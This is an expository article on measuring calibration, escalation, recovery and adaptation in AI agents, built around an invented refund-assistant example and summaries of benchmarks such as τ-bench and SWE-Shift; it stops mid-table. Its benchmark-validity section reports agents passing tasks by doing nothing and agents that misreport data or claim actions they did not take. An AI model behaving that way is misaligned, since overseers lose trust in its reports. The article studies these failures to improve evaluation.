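# Measuring adaptation, escalation and recovery in deployed AI systems

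## What is measured, and why task success is not enough

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by using software tools to look up records, send messages, change bookings or move money. A deployed agent faces situations that nobody has fully described to it. It has to infer what is happening from partial evidence, adapt when the facts or rules change, leave some decisions to a person, and recover when a tool fails. Researchers study some of these abilities under headings such as calibration, robustness and selective prediction, but the most common measurement is still the task success rate, the share of test tasks that end in the right result.

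*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used customer-service test, shows how such a rate is produced. A language model plays the customer, and an agent serves that customer using a set of tools and a written policy. The test scores each conversation by comparing the database at the end with an annotated goal state. This method is easy to apply and leaves little to opinion, but it ignores everything that happened on the way to that final state.

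### One refund request

In this invented example, an AI assistant handles refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that an $80 parcel has not arrived. The carrier's record shows no scan for nine days, and the assistant concludes, with 80% confidence, that the parcel is lost. Before paying, it rechecks the refund policy and finds that the shop has just changed it to require offering a replacement before any refund. The customer declines the replacement. The assistant can then pay without approval or ask a clerk to check, which costs $8 of working time. It asks the clerk, who approves the refund, and then sends the payment order. The payment service does not respond in time, so nobody yet knows whether the $80 was sent.

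Whether the parcel is lost, what the customer wants and what happened to the payment are inferred states, which the system cannot observe directly and must conclude from evidence. Confidence in inferred states is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. For example, of all the parcels that the assistant calls lost at 80% confidence, about 80 in 100 should really be lost. A single parcel cannot show whether confidence is calibrated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks, asking agents after each task how confident they are that they succeeded. That is a slightly different quantity, since an assistant may be rightly sure that it issued a refund but wrong about whether the parcel was lost.

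The new policy is a context shift, which is a change in the task, the environment, the user or the rules after the system was built or began a task. Adaptation means making the change in behaviour that the new situation warrants (here, offering a replacement) and leaving the rest of the behaviour alone. If the shop had only redesigned the policy page, no change would have been warranted. Adaptation is usually summarised by the adaptation gap, which is the success rate in the original situation minus the success rate in the changed one. If the assistant handles 90 of 100 requests correctly under the old policy and 70 of 100 under the new one, the gap is 20 percentage points.

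Escalation is handing a decision to a person, by asking a question, requesting approval or transferring the case. It is justified when its expected cost, given the information available to the system at the time, is lower than that of acting. At 80% confidence that the parcel is lost, paying the customer $80 carries a 20% chance of paying wrongly, an expected loss of $16. Asking the clerk costs $8, so the assistant should ask, at least if the clerk always finds out the truth and a short wait does the customer no harm. The escalation remains justified even if the parcel turns out to be lost. An escalation is missed when the system acts although escalating would have been justified, and needless when the system escalates although acting had the lower expected cost.

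If the assistant resends the order after the timeout and the original had gone through, the customer receives $160. If it gives up, the customer may receive nothing. Recovery means reaching a correct final state after a fault without causing new damage. Here, that requires checking whether the original order went through before sending another. Testers create such situations on purpose, a practice known as fault injection.

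### What a success score leaves out

Suppose the assistant had skipped the clerk and paid at once. In four out of five such cases, the parcel really is lost, so the database matches the goal state and the score records a success. In the fifth, it records a failure. The assistant reasoned identically in all five cases, so the score depends on whether the parcel was lost, not on how well the assistant judged the case. Now suppose the assistant transfers the case to a clerk who will issue the refund tomorrow. The database contains no refund when the conversation ends. If the goal state includes one, the careful assistant fails even though the reckless one that paid at once passes.

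Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would reverse both verdicts. They count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as reliable behavior when a system detects that its conclusion lacks support and hands the matter to a person. They propose what to count but do not provide a way to see the reasoning, which is the harder part.

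An agent can pass some benchmark tasks by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse these tasks, which leaves the database unchanged, but an empty response also leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues consider this a violation of task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test.

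Agents that do act can also pass for the wrong reasons. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three language models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) four times on each τ-bench task in the retail and airline domains, then used a judge model to check the full transcripts. A success counted only if the agent had also followed the policy and described it correctly, reported data faithfully, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successes failed at least one of these checks. In retail, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their order. A few successes were accidental because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action,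 before the agent could carry it out.

The gate behind those percentages counts a misdescribed rule the same as a forbidden refund, so the rate of serious violations must be lower than the reported range if many of the violations are minor. GPT-5 was also both one of the models tested and the judge. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of behaviour cannot detect flawed reasoning behind a correct output. The refund assistant's lucky payment could therefore pass all six checks if no written rule required it to consult a clerk.

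An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks has the same success rate as one that fails on a random tenth. An operator can route tasks elsewhere only when the failures are predictable. Across 15 models released over about two years, they found that overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. The evidence comes from two benchmarks, so it is more a reason not to infer reliability from accuracy than proof of a general law.

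Much the same holds for repairs. The database ends up identical whether the payment went smoothly or the assistant cleaned up after a timeout. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) similarly argues that when AI advises human decision-makers, accuracy does not distinguish errors that people catch and correct from errors that pass unnoticed into later decisions. Lee proposes computing the measures from the record of the interaction, including overrides, reversals and escalations. For the refund assistant, that means keeping the log of tool calls and messages and scoring the decisions in it.

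### Reference judgments and the four outcomes

Scoring a decision requires a reference judgment of what the system should have done with the information it had. This judgment may come from a written rule, expert reviewers or a cost calculation like the one above. It must exclude information that emerged later. If reviewers know that the parcel turned up at a neighbour's house, they will tend to call the payment reckless, whatever the tracking record showed that morning.

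Reference answers can be wrong, and then every measure that relies on them is wrong too. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including faulty answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose on the cleaned set, and measured calibration improved for most agents, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

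A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes when compared with a sound reference. Suppose the refund assistant handles 100 requests and, according to the reference, 20 of them should go to a clerk.

| | Reference: ask a clerk (20) | Reference: act alone (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks (25) | 15 hits | 10 false alarms |
| Assistant acts (75) | 5 misses | 70 correct rejections |

A miss is a justified escalation that the assistant failed to make, and a false alarm is an escalation that it made needlessly. Precision is the share of the assistant's escalations that were justified, 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of justified escalations that it made, 15 of 20, or 75%. The assistant agrees with the reference in 85 of 100 cases, but an assistant that never escalates would agree in 80, with a recall of zero. An assistant that always escalates has perfect recall and a precision of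 20%. Testers need both precision and recall because an assistant can easily raise either one alone by behaving absurdly.

The same table applies to other decisions, such as whether the assistant noticed a timeout, and to the judges that researchers use to score agents. Cao and colleagues read by hand all 131 airline successes that their judge model had flagged as corrupt and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. These percentages measure the judge's precision but not its recall, because reading only the flagged cases cannot reveal violations that the judge missed.

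### Matched pairs

Testers can use a reference judgment to tell whether a decision was right, but not how a fault or a new rule affected the outcome, because some requests would have gone wrong anyway. To measure that effect, they need a matched pair of runs that differ only in the condition under test. For example, the assistant handles the same customer, parcel and policy twice, once with a working payment service and once with a timeout. If both runs fail, the timeout doesn't explain the failure.

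Suppose that in 100 such pairs, 80 requests succeed without the timeout, and 56 of those 80 also succeed with it. The conditional recovery rate counts only the faulted runs whose matched run without a fault succeeded, so it is 56/80, or 70%. If 4 of the 20 requests that failed without the timeout happen to succeed with it, the overall success rate with the timeout is 60%. Dividing that by the 80% success rate without the timeout gives 75%. The extra five points come from those 4 requests, which had no successful normal run to recover to.

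Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio of this second kind, capped at 1. They run the same tasks with and without injected faults, then divide the average success rate with faults by the average without. This is close to a matched pair, but it compares averages rather than individual runs. They inject faults with a probability of 0.2, so some runs in the faulted condition may have no fault, which would raise the ratio. They run each task five times, and outcomes vary even though they set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where the provider allows it. A single pair can therefore differ by chance, so a tester has to repeat the runs both with and without the fault before attributing the difference to the timeout.

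Matched pairs of runs work equally well for measuring adaptation. In each pair, one run keeps the old refund policy throughout and the other switches to a new one midway. The adaptation gap is the difference in success rates between the two kinds of run over many pairs.

### Layered evaluation

Scoring the steps of a process separately predates language-model agents. It grew out of research on user-adaptive software, which infers something about a user and adjusts to it. For example, a teaching system might estimate what a student knows and mark the links worth following next. Evaluators commonly compared a version with adaptation against a version without it. *Layered evaluation of interactive adaptive systems* (Paramythis, Weibelzahl and Masthoff, 2010) describes how this could go wrong. In 1998, Brusilovsky and Eklund tested whether adaptive link marking helped students learn, but found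 no statistically significant difference and could not determine why. A later reinterpretation considered the student models and the adaptations separately. It concluded that the models were accurate enough but the adaptations based on them were probably unsuitable for those students, so improving the models would have been unlikely to help.

*Layered evaluation of adaptive learning systems* (Brusilovsky, Karagiannidis and Sampson, 2004) proposed evaluating user modelling and adaptation decisions separately, rather than evaluating such systems "as a whole". Paramythis and colleagues distinguish five layers: collecting data, interpreting it, maintaining a model of the user and the situation, choosing an adaptation, and carrying it out. In the refund case, the corresponding questions are whether the assistant fetched the right tracking record, how it interpreted nine days without a scan, whether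 its belief about the parcel was sound, whether it was right to offer a replacement and then ask a clerk, and whether the offer and the payment order went out as intended.

For the fourth layer, Paramythis and colleagues ask whether the system's decisions are the best ones *given* that it has inferred the user's properties correctly. This condition makes it possible to locate the fault. For example, suppose refund assistant A forms the right belief about the parcel in 90% of cases and, when the belief is right, chooses the right action 80% of the time. Assistant B forms the right belief in 80% of cases and then chooses correctly 90% of the time. If a wrong belief always leads to a wrong result and execution never fails, both get the same end-to-end score of 72% (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.9). But if both are given a verified statement of where the parcel is, A gets 80% of the decisions right and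 B gets 90%. A's developers should therefore work on how it applies the policy, and B's on how it reads the evidence.

The layers need not be separate components, and Paramythis and colleagues present the distinction between choosing and carrying out more as an aid to thinking than as a description of real software. A language-model agent often interprets and chooses in the same stretch of generated text, so the tester has to separate the two from outside, either by supplying a verified state, as above, or by asking the agent to state its interpretation of the situation before it acts. Either method may change the behaviour being tested. For example, an agent told that a parcel is lost may act more boldly than one that worked it out.

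Scoring each layer separately does not replace testing the whole. Paramythis and colleagues keep the overall test because the theory behind an adaptation can be false. The shop's new rule presumably assumes that customers with lost parcels are content with a replacement. An assistant could apply that rule faultlessly at every layer, and the shop would learn only from complaints or lost business that the customers had wanted their money back.

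## Whether confidence in an inferred state is deserved

The refund assistant pays or asks a clerk depending on its percentage confidence that a parcel is lost, so a tester has to check the percentage as well as the conclusion. How to check it depends on what the percentage refers to. Confidence in a statement about the record, such as "the carrier's record shows no scan for nine days", is deserved if the statement matches the record. Confidence that the parcel is lost is deserved only if about that percentage of such parcels are lost, and the record may be wrong or incomplete. Confidence that the customer would rather have money than a replacement rests only on a few lines of text from the customer.

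Confidence estimates mostly come from the model itself. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) uses several common ones on biomedical questions: the probability the model gives its preferred option, the share of five repeated answers that match its main answer, and its own rating of its certainty from 1 to 5. These measures suit answers better than inferred states. If the depot's scanner is broken, the assistant can read the same record five times, conclude each time that the parcel is lost, and still be wrong.

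Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, treat unreliable tools and environments as a separate source of uncertainty, which a model cannot gauge by examining itself. They add that an agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, but should look up a fact it doesn't know or defer to someone else. An agent can't choose among these responses using only a single confidence percentage.

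### Finding out what the hidden state was

To score confidence, a tester has to know which conclusions were true. The surest way is to set the state in advance. For example, the tester decides that a parcel is lost, writes a tracking record to match, and sees what the assistant concludes. The truth is then certain, but the evidence may be unrealistic. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) created unclear shopping requests by deleting details such as colour from complete ones. Some real customers who ask for a shirt without naming a colour would be happy with any, and Matsnev wants future tests to use naturally occurring ambiguity.

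Facts that emerge later concern real cases, but some are more likely to emerge than others. A customer whose parcel arrives the day after the refund has a financial reason not to report it. Suppose that 20 of 100 refunded parcels eventually arrive and half of those customers report it. The shop's records then show 90 lost parcels instead of 80, so an assistant that claimed 90% confidence looks calibrated even though it was ten percentage points too confident. The shop can avoid this by asking the carrier to trace a random sample of parcels, regardless of what the assistant decided about them.

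When nothing will later confirm a person's true state, testers can ask a panel of experts to judge it. Experts disagree, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes datasets that give each case a single label from datasets that keep the whole spread of human judgments. This choice affects measured calibration. Suppose six of ten reviewers think the caller is distressed in each of 100 calls. If the tester keeps only the majority label, an assistant that gives a 60% probability of distress for every call is scored as right every time and looks 40 points underconfident. Keeping the spread removes this artefact, though a panel can also agree and be wrong.

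Users are best placed to know what they want, and they can report their own state. But they may answer carelessly or out of politeness, and knowing that a system is analysing them can change how they behave. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, cite earlier research in which users stopped responding spontaneously and adjusted their style once they expected to be analysed.

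Some states are also much easier to verify than others. A tester can check an age estimate against a birth certificate, but has to rely on panels and self-reports to judge whether someone was distressed during a call. If the two conflict, the measured calibration depends on which one the tester believes.

### Three scores for the same 500 claims

Suppose the shop has reliable answers for 500 cases in which the assistant said that a parcel was lost.

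| Stated confidence | Cases | Parcel really lost | Share lost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups claims by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and the share of true claims in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. In this example, ECE is (200/500) × 0.15 + (300/500) × 0 = 0.06. Zero is perfect, but a low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. Since 330 of the 500 parcels (66%) were lost, an assistant that always states 0.66 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which claims are more likely to be right. Lin and colleagues point out this problem for constant guesses in general.

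The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the parcel was lost and 0 if it was not. A claim made at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false. The assistant's overall score is (150 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 + 180 × 0.16 + 120 × 0.36) / 500 = 0.228. Lower is better, and always stating 0.66 would score 0.2244. That is slightly better than the assistant's score, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the assistant's varying confidence did no better than a constant 0.66.

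Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score shows why. The base rate alone gives a score of 0.2244. The score rises by 0.009 because claims at 0.9 come true only 75% of the time, and falls by 0.0054 because the assistant separates a group that is 75% lost from a group that is 60% lost. If the shop replaced every 0.9 with 0.75, the 0.009 penalty would disappear and the score would improve to 0.219. The Brier score rewards both accurate percentages and useful distinctions, so a developer can't tell from the total alone which of the two is lacking.

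Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The assistant's AUROC for these 500 claims is 0.58, only slightly better than chance.

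AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 0.58 whether the upper group is scored 0.75, 0.9 or 0.99. It is suitable for deciding which 50 cases a clerk should read first, but not for calculating a loss. At a score of 0.9, the expected loss from paying an $80 claim is $8, the same as the cost of the clerk. At the true rate of 75%, the expected loss is $20.

A high AUROC can also come from something other than confidence, such as the length of an attempt. In a simulated household where agents carry out chores, Matsnev combined the confidence from every step into one score per attempt by taking the geometric mean. Across three prompting methods, this score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Random numbers in place of the confidences did about as well, at 0.92 to 0.94, and dividing one by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed attempts took more steps,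 and the combined score tends to shrink as steps accumulate, so it was mostly measuring length.

### What an average conceals

The assistant's confidence matches its accuracy at 0.6 but is 15 points too high at 0.9, where it is most likely to pay without asking. In a group of 200, chance rarely moves the share of correct inferences by more than about six points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The ECE of 0.06 averages over all confidence levels, so readers would see the gap only if the shop reported each level separately.

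Errors can also cancel out within a confidence level. Suppose that half of the 300 claims at 0.6 concern city addresses, where 120 of 150 parcels are lost, and half concern rural addresses, where 60 of 150 are. The overall rate is exactly 60%, even though the assistant is 20 points underconfident about city addresses and 20 points overconfident about rural ones. Different inferred states also need separate results, because combining them can hide errors. If the shop adds 500 perfectly calibrated claims about whether a payment went through, the overall ECE halves to 0.03, but the assistant's judgment of parcels hasn't improved.

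*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust averages. Its example is a bridge that alternates safe 2-metre spans with dangerous 8-metre ones. The average span is 5 metres, but long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the span under someone walking across averages 6.8 metres. Similarly, a test that weights every kind of case equally understates the risk if customers mostly bring the kind that the system handles badly. This is an economic model rather than a measurement, but a shop can check whether it applies by comparing its test cases with its real traffic.

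Splitting the results also makes them noisier. In a group of 20 claims with a true rate of 60%, the observed share will often be ten points off, so even a perfectly calibrated assistant will show some calibration error. Lin and colleagues warn that ECE also depends on how the tester divides the claims into groups, and that this choice can change which of two methods looks better. Readers therefore need the number of cases in each group along with the gap.

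### Scores for a caller's state

Calibration requires a system to give similar scores when it is given the same evidence twice. Krzemińska and colleagues tested this for 213 metrics that language models can produce about a conversation, including signs of emotion, engagement, thinking style and intention. They used recordings and transcripts of 15 Polish contact-centre calls, divided into 552 segments. Three models that accept audio (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored every segment four times under identical conditions.

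The researchers measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which compares variation between segments (B) with variation between reruns of the same segment (W). With k runs, the coefficient is (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W) for a single run and (B − W) / B for the average of all the runs. For example, with four runs, B = 20 and W = 2, a single run scores 0.69 and the average scores 0.90. Krzemińska and colleagues called a metric excellent if its coefficient was 0.9 or above.

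Only 31 of the 213 metrics, or 14.6%, were excellent for a single run in all three models. This standard is strict because one weak model excludes a metric. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 46 excellent metrics, GPT-4o audio had 88 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 126. An operator that uses one model would care more about that model's count, but an upgrade can change it. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, the number of excellent personalisation metrics, which concern lasting preferences and style, fell from 11 to 4 out of 12, although the newer version was more repeatable overall. Emotion was the weakest large category for both versions, with 3 and 4 excellent metrics out of 64.

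These results are discouraging for a system that reacts during a call. If its frustration score rises between two segments, the caller may have become more frustrated, or the model may just have produced a different number. The assistant might then apologise or transfer the call even though the caller's mood had not changed. Averaging four runs raised the number of metrics that were excellent in all three models to 89, but four runs per segment take longer and cost more. That matters less when analysing a call afterwards than during a live conversation.

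A repeatable score can still be wrong. Even among the 31 metrics, only 9 showed near-ideal agreement in value between every pair of models, and when two models consistently give the same segment different scores, at least one must be wrong. The study had no independent measure of the callers' states, so it cannot provide a calibration error for any metric. Its sample of fifteen calls was also small and narrow. If all the callers were fairly calm, a distress metric would get a low coefficient just because there was little variation to detect. An operator therefore has reason to repeat the test on its own calls, including some with distressed callers, rather than assume that its metrics would pass.

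### Unclear requests and difficult actions

An agent may have low confidence because the next step is difficult or because the user has not said enough. Matsnev tested whether agents recognise unclear requests better when they report these two sources of doubt separately. At each step, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and how confident it is in its chosen action. If the incompleteness rating reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. Matsnev compared this method with two prompts that ask for a single confidence score, one of which also keeps earlier scores in the agent's context.

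Five models worked on about 100 tasks per method in each of two environments, an online shop and the simulated household. Matsnev had removed information from half the tasks, so that an instruction to put a mug on a desk, for example, became an instruction to put a mug somewhere. If an agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full instruction and continued.

Matsnev scored the decision to ask with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. Averaged over the five models, splitting the ratings gave an F1 of 0.68 in the household, compared with 0.39 and 0.50 for the single-score prompts. In the shop, the F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.18 and 0.21.

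These are large improvements over weak baselines. An agent that asked about every task would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The split ratings score about the same as that agent in the household and much lower in the shop, where GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the unclear requests. F1 favors constant asking because it gives no credit for correctly staying silent, but the results are not much better on plain accuracy. The agents made the right choice in about 68% of household tasks and 49% of shopping tasks, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty seems worthwhile, but prompting alone does not make the estimates good.

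Every method also produced overconfident agents. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on the method and test. Average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the split ratings. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents using their reasoning for self-assessment instead of the task. That is plausible, but with roughly 2,500 runs per method, a 1.6-point drop could also be chance.

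### Confidence over the course of a task

An agent that could predict its own failure early could stop or ask for help before doing much damage. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence gives this warning. Five models answered difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts eventually succeeded, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.34.

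Discrimination improved far more than calibration. No signal the researchers tested, including stated confidence, had a mean AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, but stated confidence reached 0.85 at the end. The final percentage is therefore useful for sorting finished attempts, even though it is a poor estimate of the chance of success. Li and colleagues found that restarting low-confidence attempts after they finished gave higher accuracy than interrupting them partway through, for a similar number of steps.

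They attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which agents abandon one line of search for another. An agent may rightly have low confidence in its current search and still succeed with the next one. They also tested three models on command-line tasks, where earlier actions alter files and constrain later ones. Agents switched less often there, and AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78. This fits the explanation, but the two kinds of task differ in many other ways.

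Training can bring an agent's confidence closer to its actual success rate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for predicting, at each step, whether the whole attempt will succeed. In a simulated household, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of task success. The agent improved mainly by recognising at the first step which tasks were too hard. It still had difficulty telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which an agent must do to judge whether its current attempt has gone wrong.

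An operator also cannot get the reliability of a whole task by multiplying the confidences of its steps. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both, and the product is 0.25. But the whole task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

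The same applies to the refund assistant. If it is rightly 90% sure that the parcel is lost and rightly 90% sure that the customer wants money, the chance that both are true is 81% only if the two are independent. Otherwise it can be anywhere from 80% to 90%. The range widens quickly with more steps.

Lin and colleagues also measured calibration at several points along real agent runs of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling all the points hid overconfidence that appeared late. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, the larger calibration gap came in the middle. Because the worst point differs between settings, testers should report calibration at fixed points in a task.

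### Confidence after a context shift

Confidence that was deserved can become undeserved without any change in the assistant. Suppose half of all missing-parcel claims concern parcels that really are lost, and nine days without a scan is four times as common for lost parcels as for the others. Nine days without a scan then turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, so the assistant should be 80% confident that the parcel is lost. Later, the carrier repairs a depot that had been losing parcels, and only a quarter of claims concern lost parcels. The same evidence now turns odds of 1 to 3 into 4 to 3, or 57%, so an assistant that still says 80% is 23 points too confident.

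In 2017, Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling, which corrects a network's probabilities with a single number fitted on cases with known answers. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* summarises the finding by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) that calibration worsens when the data change, even where accuracy is partly preserved. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same limits in models that classify satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed the calibration error under heavy cloud, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without, because the correction contained no information about clouds.

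Some language-model methods transfer better to new settings. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a calibration method that learns without being given correct answers. When tested on languages other than those used for calibration, it had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. The method's formal statistical guarantee does not hold when the language changes, so this result is evidence only about the languages tested. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. It reports better calibration on two tests of general and scientific knowledge, though some miscalibration remained.

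Corrections of this kind help only if the original confidence still distinguishes right from wrong. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* reports that AUROC falls to about 0.5, no better than chance, when biomedical questions become much harder. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.75 can correct the average, but if claims at 0.9 are true no more often than claims at 0.6, the assistant can't use confidence to choose which cases to hand over. After a policy or carrier changes, the shop therefore needs a fresh sample of verified cases, and it should check that higher confidence still means a claim is more likely to be true before it adjusts the percentages.

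### Whether people learn to correct for it

If people learn to discount an overconfident assistant, its miscalibration may do less harm. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 participants predict whether an AI was right in each of 50 trials. Participants watched moving dots for a second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could learn only from the confidence scores and the feedback after each trial. The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment.

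| Version | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher confidence when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants coped well when the AI's confidence was too high or too low, but had much more difficulty when it was reversed. In the reversed version, 44% of participants did not exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions.

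Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person's belief about the AI depends on general trust and on sensitivity to its stated confidence. In log-odds, perceived accuracy equals trust plus sensitivity times the AI's confidence. After each trial, trust and sensitivity both shift in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. The model matched 75% of individual judgments. In the overconfident version, trust fell while sensitivity rose, so participants became more sceptical in general but more attentive to differences in the AI's confidence. Participants who failed to learn the reversed version barely changed their sensitivity, even after obvious mistakes.

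However, the task was unusually easy to learn. The AI's scores separated its right and wrong answers so cleanly that an ideal observer could judge 97% of them correctly. Participants mainly had to find a cut-off. With an AUROC of 0.58, as in the parcel example, even the best cut-off would leave most of the errors in place. Participants also received immediate feedback on every trial, whereas a shop's clerk sees only the cases the assistant escalates, may wait weeks to learn where a parcel went, and never finds out about mistaken refunds that nobody reports.

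## Testing adaptation to a change in the middle of a task

Suppose the shop changes its refund policy while the assistant is handling a request, and the assistant pays the refund without first offering a replacement. A matched pair of runs can show whether the change caused the mistake, provided the change itself is fair.

### What makes a change fair

The change has to affect what the assistant should do. A new rule about gift cards has no bearing on an $80 refund to a bank card, so an assistant that never noticed the rule would pass. Changes that shouldn't affect behaviour are worth testing too, but the right response to them is to carry on. The task also has to stay solvable. If the new policy requires a signature from a manager the assistant can't contact, a failure doesn't show whether the assistant can adapt.

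The assistant must be able to find evidence of the change, for example on a policy page that it can reopen. How prominent that evidence is affects what the test measures. Announcing the new rule in a message mainly tests whether the assistant can follow it, while editing the page without an announcement also tests whether the assistant checks the page again before paying.

The tester then has to judge the result by the rules that apply after the change. The old answer key would accept a direct refund, which is the mistake the test is meant to detect. A refund that the assistant completed before the change needs separate treatment if it followed the rules in force at the time.

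Each scenario in *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a software repair task in which something changes while a coding agent is at work. Huang, Li and colleagues checked the scenarios before any agent attempted them. A prepared repair had to pass if nothing changed, and a repair that ignored the change had to fail after it happened. Two different repairs that took the change into account also had to pass, using only tools available to the agent. Requiring a second working repair guards against a test that accepts only its designer's answer.

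### Splitting one run in two

The 120 scenarios build on repair tasks from 17 software repositories. An agent starts work as usual, and at a scheduled point Huang and colleagues save everything: the files, the conversation so far, the state of the tools and the counters. They restore this state twice. One copy of the agent continues with nothing changed, and the other continues after the change. Both copies have the same history up to that point, whereas two separate attempts might have differed even before the change.

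There are 12 kinds of change, with ten scenarios each. Seven affect the code or its environment. For example, a colleague edits the code that the agent is about to edit, a new process replaces a running one, or a tool session expires. Three affect what the agent has to achieve, through a newly disclosed constraint, corrective feedback or a revised goal. The last two affect evidence, with a test result that describes an earlier state of the code or comes from a different branch or session.

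Each scenario has nine timings. Huang and colleagues take the actions in a reference solution that come before the first one that depends on the change, and mark the points from 10% to 90% of the way through them. If there are 20 such actions, the first split comes after 2 actions and the last after 18. The agent under test performs that many actions of its own, whatever they are, so a split at "90%" doesn't mean that the agent is 90% of the way through its work. With 120 scenarios, each system is tested on 1,080 pairs of scenario and timing.

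For each pair, let C be 1 if the unchanged run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let S be the same for the changed run. Joint success is R = C × S, which is 1 only if both succeed. If the agent had already finished the task correctly before the split, it gets credit for that instead, written P = 1. The two main scores are:

- paired success = the weighted average of max(R, P) over all pairs
- conditional retention = the weighted sum of R divided by the weighted sum of C

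The weights make the 12 kinds of change count equally. Conditional retention measures how many of the runs that succeed without a change still succeed when one occurs. The conditional recovery rate measures the same thing for faults.

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 80 of 100 requests correctly when the policy stays the same and 50 when it changes midway. It handles 44 correctly in both cases. The adaptation gap is then 30 percentage points, paired success is 44%, and conditional retention is 44/80, or 55%.

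### What happened to 17 coding agents

All 17 systems did worse after a change. The table gives five of them.

| System | Unchanged | Changed | Paired success | Conditional retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |
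| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.17% | 5.43% | 4.34% | 30.45% |

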